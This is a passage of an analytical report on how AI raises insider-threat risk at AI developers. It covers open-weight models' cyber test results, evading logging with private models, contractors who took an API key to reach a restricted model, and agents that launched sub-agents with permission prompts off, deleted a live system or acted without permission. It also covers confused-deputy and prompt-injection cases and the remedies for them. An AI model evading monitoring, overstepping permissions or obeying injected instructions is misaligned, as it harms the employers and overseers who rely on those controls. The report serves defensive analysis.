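AISI's headline figure for how far open-weight models lag is 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. That figure is for the best open-weight model on each kind of test, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind on long attacks. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty, though only eight of the 70 tasks were at the hardest level.

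The match with Opus 4.6 matters because that model was one of two that RAND's researchers used to solve every challenge from their novice trial. By June 2026, an employee could therefore probably have got similar results from a model that no company was monitoring. Some doubt remains because RAND's challenges were chains of steps, and GLM-5.2 did worse on long attacks than on single tasks.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. But it never managed to run code of its own choosing when given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, while the leading models did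 so for 20 of the flaws on average.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* listed GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concluded in December that the gap between open-weight and leading closed models had "broadly held" while openly available models had become more capable.

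The December ranges had stronger defences than The Last Ones. One, Doing Life, is a small company network with antivirus software on every machine, and the attacker starts inside it. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. In a harder version, where the attacker starts outside the network with no login, Kimi succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts. Each success cost about $42, and Kimi did not refuse any requests. Neither model completed the hardest range, Zero Energy, in 12 attempts each.

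Ten attempts are too few to show which of the two models is slightly better. The ranges also had no defenders responding to the attack and no cloud services, which matter a great deal at an AI developer. The results are better evidence that open-weight models have caught up with the closed models of June 2026 than that either kind could get through a particular company's defences.

The release date of a model's weights also matters for privacy. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service in October and published the weights in November, so someone who wanted to hide their conversations from Moonshot as well as from their employer had to wait about a month to run the model themselves.

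### What an employer misses by watching only its own tools

An AI developer that logs everything staff type into company AI tools, and has software search the logs for signs of an attack, may catch people who act on impulse. An employee who knows about the logging can switch to a private model that is four to seven months behind the leading model. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated, the private model would complete tasks 36% to 55% as long as those the leading model can complete.

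The lag matters very little for an attack well within the abilities of both models, but it may decide whether an attack succeeds when only the newest models can manage it. Kimi K3.1 Pro never solved Zero Energy, whereas AISI saw OpenAI's Astra models solve it reliably with their safeguards off. An employee who wanted that level of help in late 2026 had to get past a commercial service's safeguards or use an internal model.

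Monitoring company tools protects a developer more when its network is already hard to break into. An insider who can get past the controls with an open-weight model has no need to touch a tool that the employer can see, while one who needs the newest models has to use a service that somebody monitors. In either case, a lack of suspicious prompts in the company's logs is weak evidence that nobody on the staff is getting AI help with an attack.

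The advantage is also temporary. Faisal reports that AISI expects the abilities of today's closed models to reach open-weight models during 2027. A disgruntled employee can wait until then, and may still have the same badge and permissions. The delay helps the developer only if it uses those months to find and fix the flaws that an insider could exploit with a better open-weight model.

### Unreleased and less restricted models

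Unlike most companies, AI developers can give employees better AI help than a customer could buy, because their staff use new models first. Staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement. If staff get that lead on a model and an open-weight model takes another four to seven months to catch up, they have the model's capabilities for roughly five and a half to eight and a half months before anyone can run an equivalent privately.

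AI developers keep some models for internal use. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a model more capable than Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). Anthropic calls it "Model 2" and intends it only for internal use, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). OpenAI has also internally deployed an unreleased model, which disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In a statement quoted by thezvi, OpenAI says that during "limited, monitored internal use" it saw unwanted behaviour, paused access and later restored it with stronger safeguards.

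Developers also need "helpful-only" versions of their models, which don't refuse requests, because testers learn little about how well a model could carry out an attack if it refuses to help with one. Some employees can therefore legitimately use a model that has the best available hacking ability and doesn't refuse, while neither commercial accounts nor open-weight models offer both.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version that took effect in February 2026, says that a developer whose AI can dramatically speed up research should be able to argue that malicious insiders, even those with the most access, will not be significantly enabled to cause catastrophic harm. The argument has to account for "internal tools that are less restricted than product surfaces" (the versions that customers use). According to the policy, this will probably require internal rules on the use of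 models, and controls or monitoring strong enough to stop anyone, including the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff, from getting around those rules.

The policy recommends this for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendation alone. The recommendation also concerns catastrophic harm, so it would not apply to an employee who used an internal model to steal a rival team's code. Including the chief executive is still sensible, because a rule on model use does little if it exempts the people who can switch off the controls.

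OpenAI's phrase "limited, monitored" doesn't specify who decides which staff can use a model without safeguards, and for what purposes. Google's statement that baseline controls are sufficient for now is even less specific. Delaney and colleagues want developers to write a risk report whenever they deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. They propose that developers share the indicators of insider threat mainly with regulators, in confidence. This is reasonable because a public list of who can use unrestricted models would help criminals choose whom to recruit, but it would make it harder for outsiders to compare companies.

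Employers cannot always see internal use either. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its platforms for collecting human feedback. About 50,000 people had access. A software flag meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. If the flag did the same for Anthropic's own staff, the people using the least restricted models would also have left the fewest records in that system. Thezvi's outline of Anthropic's August risk report also includes "an instance of unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources".

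Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most internal use of its leading models as agents, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The monitoring is "offline", meaning that it examines activity after the event, which may be too late to stop a theft. The company is also building controls to prevent staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, but these may not stop someone who tries to do so deliberately.

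### What a private model does not know

A private model has no information about the company's own systems. In the test of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI gave the model access to the simulated network from the start, so it could explore the network directly. An employee who consults a model at home has to supply that information in some other way.

An employee who describes the systems to an AI from memory leaves no trace at work, but has to act as a go-between, like the novices in RAND's trial. This works better for general questions, such as what a particular kind of security product looks for, than for a long attack in which each step depends on the result of the last.

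Open-weight models are relatively good at general questions. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that their remaining disadvantage is less a lack of basic security knowledge than difficulty staying reliable and efficient through a long operation. For someone who mainly wants advice, the lag may therefore be shorter than AISI's tests on whole networks suggest.

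Copying internal files out of the company gives the model more information, but the employer may detect the copying or discover it later, as Google did with Ding's uploads. The copied material may also be less useful than it appears, because models that only read code report many false alarms, as in AISI's test of its own platform. The employee would still need to try the suspected flaws on the live system, where the employer could notice.

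An employee who connected a private agent to the company's network would not need to describe or copy anything for it. But the agent would have to run on a company machine or communicate with one, and a developer that restricts unapproved software and outgoing connections could block it or at least record the attempt, even without seeing the employee's conversation with the agent.

An internal agent has the opposite strengths, since it may already be connected to the company's documents and directories. The allegations against Alfozan fit this division. No outside model could have told him where OpenAI's executives met. He allegedly worked on the recorder with an outside chatbot, where OpenAI could not see it.

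## Which employees, contractors and vendors become a greater risk?

AI assistance probably raises the risk most among people who work near an AI developer's models but not for the developer, such as data-labelling contractors, suppliers' employees and data-centre workers. There are many of them, and another company usually vets them. Office, legal, sales and facilities staff also gain new skills, but most of them start with less access to the model weights. People hired under false pretences use AI to pass as engineers and so get an engineer's access.

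| Group | What they can often reach | What AI adds | What AI can't supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, legal and sales staff | Contracts, product plans, personnel and customer records | Hacking skill; explanations of technical documents | An account on research systems |
| Facilities staff | Meeting rooms and equipment | Help with electronics | A login to anything important |
| Data-labelling contractors | Models in testing; feedback used in training | Help finding flaws in the labelling platform | A direct route to the weights |
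| Suppliers' employees | Data that the developer keeps in their products | Help getting from those products into the developer's systems | Familiarity with the developer's staff |
| Data-centre and cloud staff | The machines that run the models | Knowledge of specialised hardware and software | Encryption keys and colleagues' approval |
| Fraudulent remote hires | Whatever the job allows | The ability to get the job and keep it | A genuine identity |

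### Office, legal, sales and facilities staff

A company lawyer may read patent drafts and reports of security incidents. A recruiter knows who works on which project, and this would help someone looking for an accomplice. AI hardly makes such material easier to steal, but it helps people understand what they have found. A sales manager who comes across a long design document can ask a model which pages a competitor would pay for. Companies that leave research documents open to all staff have had some protection because most readers couldn't follow them.

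Expert help matters more when an office worker wants something outside their own permissions. The models in AISI's test of its own platform started from a researcher's machine. A salesperson may have no account on the research systems and would first need to find a way to reach that starting point.

The developer also controls the salesperson's laptop. Anthropic's policy page (2026) lists security measures that the company planned in October 2024, including allowing only approved software to run on staff computers and dividing information among several clearance levels. Blocking unapproved software makes it harder for any employee to run a private AI agent on a work computer, however capable the agent is.

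Cleaners, guards and maintenance workers have a different advantage in that they can enter rooms when nobody else is there. The engineer accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI had to explain why he was near an executive conference room, which a cleaner wouldn't have to do. A chatbot could help a cleaner build a similar device, but anyone can buy a simple recorder in a shop, so the chatbot would mostly help with features such as encryption and live listening. Anthropic's 2024 plans also included regular sweeps for listening devices, which work equally well whether a cleaner or an engineer planted the device.

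### Contractors who reached Mythos Preview

Data-labelling contractors, most of whom work for outside vendors, write prompts, rate a model's answers and sometimes try to make it misbehave. Developers use the results to train and test models, so the contractors need access to those models, occasionally before release.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, disclosed that a few of these contractors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. They used the key to access several models they were not authorized to use, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too good at hacking for general release.

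Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026. By then the route had been open for several weeks, as The Next Web reported, and for about two of those weeks it had provided access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of the tip and closed the route the same day. The contractors took no model weights, reached no customer data and did not breach the company's core networks. Their access ran through the vendors' environment, not the service that Anthropic's customers use, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

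Anthropic responded within 90 minutes of the tip. But its own monitoring apparently hadn't found the misuse in the several weeks before, and that matters more for judging the risk from contractors.

Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low. The blogger thezvi agrees that the contractors are unlikely to have worked on biological weapons. He would worry more about distillation, which means training another model on the first one's answers, though he offers no evidence that this happened. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic considers roughly 10,000 transcripts enough for a serious distillation attack. Collecting that many in two weeks takes about 700 a day, which a few people typing by hand would struggle to do but a short program with a working key could manage.

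The published accounts don't describe the flaw or mention whether the contractors used AI to find it, so the incident isn't evidence of uplift. It does show that a small breach of permissions can lead to expert help, because someone who obtains a key to a leading hacking model can use that model to plan the next step. Safeguards may still have limited what the contractors could do with the model. The accounts mention only biological filters as missing, and Anthropic (2026) reports that separate safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to do harmful hacking tasks.

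In April, Fortune relayed a Bloomberg report about what may be the same episode. It wrote that a group had been using Mythos Preview since its release, and was able to do so partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup that supplies AI training data. The group had not used the model for cyberattacks. The month, the model and the route through a vendor all match Anthropic's later account, but that account describes a flaw that yielded an API key, while Fortune described a guessed location.

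If the press account is right, the group needed very little hacking skill, because a contractor's login and a leaked naming convention were enough. The Next Web concluded that the group had found a gap between Anthropic's controls and its vendors' more than it had bypassed Anthropic's security.

### Contractor chats without biological-weapons filters

The August report also covered the eleven months when Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off on the same platforms. Most of the roughly 50,000 people with access could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of only rating fixed answers, and together they generated about 133 million exchanges.

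The Next Web reported that Anthropic had left vetting to its vendors. Many of them could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker that Anthropic considers when planning for the risk of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and that a job testing the models' defences would have given them what they needed. Its previous risk report, in February, had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low".

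After discovering the gap, Anthropic had its Claude Sonnet 5 model check everything people had typed during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from exercises in which contractors tested the models' defences, and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 exercise transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

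This is fairly good evidence about contractors doing ordinary work, but weaker evidence about those who tested the models' defences, because a harmful question from them would have looked like part of the job. If the random sample of 30 came from the 378 flagged exercise transcripts, a single malicious conversation among the 378 had about a 92% chance of being left out. Anthropic's main reassurance is that most conversations were short, whereas it expects real progress towards a weapon to take repeated help over weeks.

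The number of contractors matters as well as their access. In the earlier worked example, a company of 2,000 people had an expected 0.95 malicious employees who lacked access to the weights but could get past the controls with AI help. At the same invented rate of one malicious person in 1,000, 50,000 contractors would include 50. If only 1.9% of those 50 could get from a vendor's platform to the weights, they would add as much risk as those employees. That percentage may be far too high for people outside the company's network, but one in 1,000 could be too low if a vendor screens its workers poorly.

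Contractors can do harm through their assigned work because their ratings help shape how a model behaves. A contractor could use AI to produce many plausible but misleading ratings, although the developer may compare ratings from different people and drop the outliers. In the August report, Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, including through poisoned data, as low. thezvi is less sure, because someone could introduce a flaw for a limited purpose and cause much worse damage than they intended.

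### Suppliers' employees

A supplier's employee can be an insider at dozens of companies at once. Support engineers for personnel or sales software, for instance, may be able to open a customer's records to fix a fault. Cathedral's agents had to break into such software to read Anthropic's business data, but some of the suppliers' own staff may already have been able to read it.

AI helps vendors' staff most where their company's product connects to the AI developer's network. A support engineer knows the product well but knows very little about the network. An agent could work out which of the developer's systems the product connects to and what those connections permit. The criminals who took over a company's cloud systems with one stolen developer token knew less about their starting point than a support engineer would.

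Suppliers also hold information that helps other attackers. Data stolen from Mercor helped the group that reportedly found Mythos Preview, whether or not Mercor's staff had access to the model. An AI developer can't interview a supplier's employees or watch them work, but it can decide what to store in the supplier's product and what the product may connect to. Those decisions limit what the supplier's support engineers can do, however skilled they are.

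### People hired under false pretences

AI adds to the skill of the people discussed so far, who already have access, and it also helps fraudulent applicants gain access.

The best-documented cases involve North Korea, whose government earns money by placing workers in remote technical jobs under stolen or invented identities. In June 2025, the US Justice Department announced that these workers had got jobs at more than 100 US companies. Accomplices in the United States kept the employers' laptops in their homes so the workers could log in from abroad and appear to be local. One employer was a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, and prosecutors alleged that someone abroad used the company's laptop to access sensitive technical files.

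The following month, a court sentenced Christina Chapman, who had run one of these "laptop farms" from her home in Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. Her scheme involved 309 US businesses and brought in more than $17 million.

In an August 2025 threat report, Anthropic described how North Korean workers used Claude to invent convincing career histories, pass technical interviews and do the work once hired. Anthropic concluded that these workers seemed unable to write code, or even communicate professionally, without the model. North Korea had previously trained such workers for years, which limited how many it could send, and AI removed much of that limit.

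Anthropic could see what the workers typed, but not how they performed in meetings or how satisfied their managers were. The workers it noticed may also have been the ones who depended most on Claude. Still, someone who can't program but holds a programming job is a serious problem for any employer that treats a technical interview as evidence of who an applicant is.

Most of these workers seem to want a salary, and none of the cases above involved model weights. But the FBI warned in January 2025 that some North Korean workers had copied their employers' code to personal accounts and, in some cases, threatened to publish it unless the company paid. They stole the code using the access their jobs gave them, much as Levandowski and Ding did.

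An AI developer would find it harder than most companies to notice that a new engineer relied entirely on AI. The Next Web reported that Claude writes a large majority of the code that goes into Anthropic's products, so heavy use of it is normal there. An impostor who would once have lost the job after a month could now stay long enough to earn colleagues' trust and wider permissions.

Identity checks are more effective against such applicants than ability tests, because a chatbot can help them answer an interviewer's questions but can't help them collect a laptop in person with a genuine passport. A developer can require in-person collection for its own engineers, but this is much harder to enforce for tens of thousands of contractors recruited by several vendors. Anthropic has admitted that an attacker could probably have got a job with such a vendor, which suggests that an impostor might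 have a better chance by applying to one.

### Data-centre workers and the dispute over cloud staff

AI developers run many of their models in data centres that belong to other companies. Technicians there have physical access to the machines, and some of the cloud provider's engineers administer the software that the developer's own software runs on. An egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave over the network, doesn't stop someone from carrying a storage drive out of the building. Encryption makes a stolen drive useless without the key, but a running model's weights normally have to be readable inside the machine.

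A data-centre technician already has the physical access that RAND's experts expected weak attackers to lack. The technician may not know how an AI developer arranges its models across thousands of chips, but can learn much of this from an AI assistant. The technician would still have to avoid detection by cameras, colleagues and the provider's logs.

In November 2025, a dispute arose over whether such people count as insiders. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably not meeting its own security commitments. He reasoned that a company's weights can be no safer than the computers they run on, which the cloud provider controls. Anthropic had committed to withstanding corporate espionage teams, and Habryka argued that this should include teams at Amazon and Google, which host its models and also build competing ones. He thought a team backed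 by senior managers at either company could probably get the weights, in which case Anthropic had broken its commitment.

Jason Clinton, a senior member of Anthropic's security staff, replied that the company applied the same standard of protection in cloud environments as everywhere else, without exception. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. He was denying the charge that Anthropic had quietly exempted its cloud providers, but outsiders can't judge from his reply whether the protection would work against the providers themselves.

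Anthropic put its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard into effect in May 2025. The standard covers corporate espionage but not sophisticated insiders, as ai.rud.is notes. Anthropic had widened that exclusion in the same month. Until then, according to Anthropic, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The summary of the change does not specify whether an insider has to work for Anthropic, so it may not be clear whether a cloud engineer qualifies. The standard promises to stop a cloud engineer who counts as part of a rival's espionage team, but not one who counts as a sophisticated insider.

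A cloud provider's staff qualify as insiders under the US cybersecurity agency's broad definition, which better describes what they can do. But Anthropic should not rely on that definition when deciding which attackers it has promised to stop, because counting more people as insiders would shorten that list.

AI adds most to the abilities of a single technician with a grievance or a bribe, who lacks the experts' knowledge and doesn't share the company's interest in its reputation. Habryka's argument concerns a cloud company acting against its own customer. Such a company already employs plenty of experts, so it would gain little from a chatbot, and it has a strong reason to hold back because other customers would leave if they found out. Anthropic expects technicians like this to work in more places. In the August 2026 report, it warned that new computing capacity is coming into use at providers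 with uneven security, according to ai.rud.is.

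## What changes when AI agents act with an employee's permissions?

An AI agent connected to a company's systems affects what an employee can reach, as well as what they know how to do. If the agent works with the employee's permissions, the employee gains no new access but can find and use what they can already reach much faster. If the agent has wider permissions, it may show the employee things they aren't allowed to see. In both cases, the company may not be able to tell from its logs whether the employee or the agent chose a particular action.

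### How an agent gets its authority

When an employee logs in, the company's systems give their computer a login token. An agent the employee starts on that computer can normally use the same token. When the agent tries to open a file, the request arrives under the employee's account, and the file server checks the employee's permissions, just as if the employee had clicked on the file.

An agent usually gets access to an employee's online services through OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program limited access to their account without sharing a password. The employee approves the connection once, and the service issues the agent a token in the employee's name. A company can also give an agent its own account, with permissions broad enough to serve everyone who might use the agent.

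An outage at Amazon's cloud division in December 2025 shows how an employer's mistakes can carry over to an AI agent. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report that engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. The agent chose to delete the environment and rebuild it, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Financial Times reported that Amazon treated such agents as extensions of the engineers who ran them, giving them the same permissions and not requiring a second person's approval.

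Amazon blames a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and argues that any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon's explanation is plausible, but it means an agent can use permissions the employer granted without realising it.

AI developers have been giving their agents more access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that in mid-2025 the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By May 2026 such access was routine, and Anthropic thinks it makes its developers more productive.

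### Permissions that nobody had used

Employees tend to accumulate permissions as they change teams, and employers are often slow to remove the old ones. Many of these leftover permissions did little harm because employees had forgotten them or had no time to search everything they could open.

At OpenAI, that search could take considerable effort. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) reports that the company's data platform held 70,000 datasets in January 2026, and that finding the right one was among the slowest parts of an analysis. By May, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent*, the platform held 90,000 datasets, and analysts could spend hours working out which tables to use.

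OpenAI built an agent that answers such questions in "minutes, not days". It searches the datasets along with Slack messages, Google Docs and Notion pages, and it saves useful corrections for next time. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the agent was still working on a question about image-generation users after 22 minutes and 41 seconds. With saved notes on where to look, it took 1 minute and 22 seconds. An insider who used a similar agent would benefit from what colleagues had already taught it about where to find information.

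AI agents could help an employee search for secrets much faster. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an employee has permission to open 5,000 internal documents and needs three minutes to judge the value of each. Reviewing them all would take 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. Fifty copies of an agent, each taking ten seconds per document, would finish in about 17 minutes.

The engineers who copied files from Google and Apple stole from their own area of work, as did most of the intellectual property thieves in the CERT cases. They may have done so partly because they knew what was there and what it was worth. An agent makes it easier to steal from other areas. A recruiter with a forgotten permission to read research documents could ask an agent which ones describe unpublished methods, and would not need to understand the answer well.

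OpenAI's agent could also help a malicious insider without breaking any rules. When a user lacks access to a dataset, the agent either reports this or switches to another dataset that the user is allowed to open. This saves analysts time, but if a restricted dataset has a loosely protected copy or summary elsewhere, the agent could lead the insider to it.

### Who chose the action?

When an agent uses a person's token, the service's log shows that person's name. *OAuth's On-Behalf-Of flow for AI agents* (2026), a post by WorkOS, which sells login software, points out that the log looks the same whether the user acted, a script ran, an agent chose the step itself, or someone stole the session.

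An agent that acts with an employee's permissions gives a malicious insider an excuse. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to gather everything useful about making training cheaper, and it opens 400 files, including 30 from a project the engineer doesn't work on. The log lists all 400 under the engineer's name. If security staff ask about the 30, the engineer can reply that the agent picked them, which may be true. An honest engineer in the same position could have trouble proving their innocence.

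An employer that keeps a transcript of the employee's instructions to the agent may have better evidence of intent than it would if the employee had opened the files by hand.

An employee's latest instruction may not explain everything an agent did. ai.rud.is describes an incident from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The employee's AI use was not being logged. Because of legacy instructions, the agent started sub-agents with their permission prompts switched off. Even a full record of what the employee typed that day might not have explained why the sub-agents ran without those checks. Agents can also act against their users' wishes. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that an agent at Meta answered a question on an internal forum without permission.

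### The confused deputy

A "confused deputy" is a program that uses its wide permissions on behalf of someone with narrow ones. The name comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, which *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) cites in its study of the same failure in AI agents.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines exactly when an agent is a confused deputy. Let *R* be the set of permitted pairs of a user (or program) and a resource. An agent is a confused deputy if it opens a resource for a user when (user, resource) is not in *R* but (agent, resource) is. For example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The agent can read the database because it also does administrative work, so it answers. It used its own permissions when it should have used the employee's, so the employee got the salaries without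 any login failure or break-in.

Ordinary software can also act on a request without checking whether the requester has the authority to make it, but AI agents are especially prone to this mistake. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes this to developers generally not training models to question a user's authority. The request may also come from someone other than the user. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that a user has told only to summarise invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that its task was read-only. The payment system then receives a valid credential and pays.

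An insider can exploit this weakness more easily than an outsider, because colleagues' agents routinely read documents, tickets and code comments that the insider is allowed to edit. Some insiders in the CERT cases recruited accomplices, and an agent that fails to check permissions could take their place.

### RAND's warning about coding assistants

In their 2026 report on algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same concern to the tools AI researchers use every day. AI developers can protect research by compartmentalising it, so that each team sees only its own part. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may undo this, because it acts as an intermediary with "broader permissions than any individual user". For example, while completing a line for an engineer on one team, it could suggest another team's secret method.

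Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish between an assistant that looks up code and one trained on it. The first kind is much easier to restrict, because the company can filter each search by the permissions of the person asking. Training mixes the code into the model's weights, which don't record who may see what, so a company would have to keep sensitive code out of the training data or give each compartment a separate model.

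RAND's second security level for insights restricts a model trained on sensitive insights to the same "security boundary" as the insights. This rule mainly targets models whose outputs leave the company. A company that drew the boundary around its entire staff could follow the rule and still leak research from one team to another.

RAND gives two examples, but neither is a known leak between compartments. In 2021, researchers corrupted an assistant's training data so that it suggested insecure code. In 2025, researchers showed that outsiders could use hidden instructions to make GitHub's Copilot Chat reveal source code and passwords from a victim's private projects, a flaw they called CamoLeak. These examples show that assistants can leak private information and that attackers can manipulate them, but not how often an ordinary suggestion reveals a colleague's secret.

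The warning matters mostly for research know-how, since model weights are far too large for an assistant to type out.

### Separate identities and narrower permissions

The proposed remedies address different parts of the problem, so a company that adopts only one may still be exposed.

| Remedy | Unused permissions | Confused deputy | Unclear logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate identity for each agent | No effect | Little effect alone | Show that an agent acted |
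| Permissions no wider than the requester's | No effect | Prevents it where every system checks | No effect |
| Short-lived permissions for one task | Large reduction, if the insider can't define the task | Limits the damage | Little effect |
| Records that link actions to instructions | May deter misuse | Help investigators trace it | Show what the person asked for |

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed of these schemes. Its authors, who include staff of OpenAI and Amazon's cloud division, submitted it as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Every agent would have a unique identifier. When an agent acted for someone, its token would name both the agent and the person, and the system it contacted would have to consider both before granting access.

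The draft also recommends credentials that expire quickly, and tokens that cover a single transaction and stop working if anyone changes its details. The language model would never see the credentials, so nobody could trick it into revealing them. Kasselman and colleagues advise against permanent API keys, which work for whoever holds them. The contractors who reached Mythos Preview used an API key. A credential that expired quickly and worked only for one identified agent would probably have been much less useful to them.

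An agent should be able to open only what the user may open (*U*), what the company allows the agent to open (*G*) and what the task requires (*T*), that is, only what is in all three sets (*U* ∩ *G* ∩ *T*). Suppose an agent could open 50,000 documents, the employee could open 5,000 and the task requires 20. Limiting the agent to the employee's permissions stops the employee from using it to open documents they couldn't open themselves (the confused deputy problem), but leaves up to 5,000 documents within easy reach. Limiting it to the task as well reduces that number to 20.

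OpenAI says its data agent applies the first of these limits. Access is "strictly pass-through", so users can query only tables they already have permission to open. Xu and colleagues describe a similar check for documents but not for the notes the agent saves to a memory shared across the company. An employee couldn't use such a note to open a restricted table, but might learn from it that the table exists and what it contains.

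The task limit is harder to apply because somebody has to decide what the task requires. If the insider describes the task and software turns that description into permissions, the insider can get broader permissions by describing a broader task. Kasselman and colleagues leave this translation outside the scope of their draft. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also treats it as an open question, since nobody can fully predict what an agent will need. RAND's third security level for insights suggests a partial answer for administrators, whose extra privileges would expire automatically and require a specific justification, such as a support ticket. This restrains an insider only if someone else has to approve the ticket.

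Several harmless tasks can also add up to a harmful one. Booth and colleagues ask how a company should decide whether someone may see an answer an agent assembled from many sources, even if that person may open each source separately. OpenAI's agent makes such combinations easy. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI's AI data agent, built by two engineers, now serves 4,000 employees*, Emma Tang, who co-wrote OpenAI's post, says that "at some point it's all in the same database", and a senior leader can combine sales, engineering and product data in one query. RAND recommends watching for repeated copying from several compartments into one place, which could catch a theft that no single permission check would stop.

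As a further safeguard for long chains of agents, *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes that a company should be able to use cryptographic proof to trace the authority for every step back to a person who granted it. In the invoice example, the finance agent would then have to show that the user had authorised a payment. The user had authorised only reading, so the payment would fail.

Records are the weakest part of the current proposals for dealing with insiders. Kasselman and colleagues list the minimum contents of an audit log, including the agent, the person it acted for, the resource, the action and the time, but not the instruction the person gave. An investigator could use such a log to prove that an agent opened the 400 files for the engineer in the earlier example, but not to determine whether the engineer had asked for the 30 suspicious ones. Booth and colleagues go further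 by proposing to track the origin of prompts and data. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions have asked NIST for a clear distinction between what a human intended and what an agent did.

None of this is a finished standard yet. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues expires in January 2027 unless they renew it. An earlier IETF draft, Senarath's *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (2025), would have had users consent to a particular agent, but it lapsed in February 2026. NIST received more than 600 responses to its concept paper. Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the notice for a November session, describes a project to demonstrate the methods as still at the planning stage.

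### What the limits cost

People readily give up safeguards that interrupt their work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 25% of interactive sessions with its coding agent begin with permission prompts switched off, and that 62% of users have switched them off at some point or told the agent to stop asking before it runs commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop reading. These figures describe Claude Code's users in general, but engineers at AI developers are unlikely to be more patient with these prompts.

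The loss of these prompts hardly matters when the user is a malicious insider, because a prompt that protects users from their agent can't protect an employer from a user who wants the agent to do something harmful and will approve it. Kasselman and colleagues make the related point that a click inside the agent's own interface must not count as authorisation. The decision has to come from a server that the user doesn't control.

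Some server-side limits are much more burdensome than others. Restricting an agent to its user's permissions seems to add fairly little burden, since OpenAI's agent does this and thousands of employees can still use it. Giving agents separate identities and keeping better records should rarely interrupt anyone, although both take work to build.

Task-specific permissions are less convenient than letting an agent use all of its user's permissions. If a job needs 20 separate permissions and the company's software correctly anticipates each one 95% of the time, the agent has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of finishing without stopping to ask for more. Similarly, Anthropic calls sandboxes, which isolate an agent from the rest of the system, safe but "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability. An AI developer could require task-specific permissions only on the few systems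 that hold model weights and its most sensitive research, and let agents elsewhere use all of their users' permissions.

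## Do access limits and two-person approval still work against an insider with expert help?

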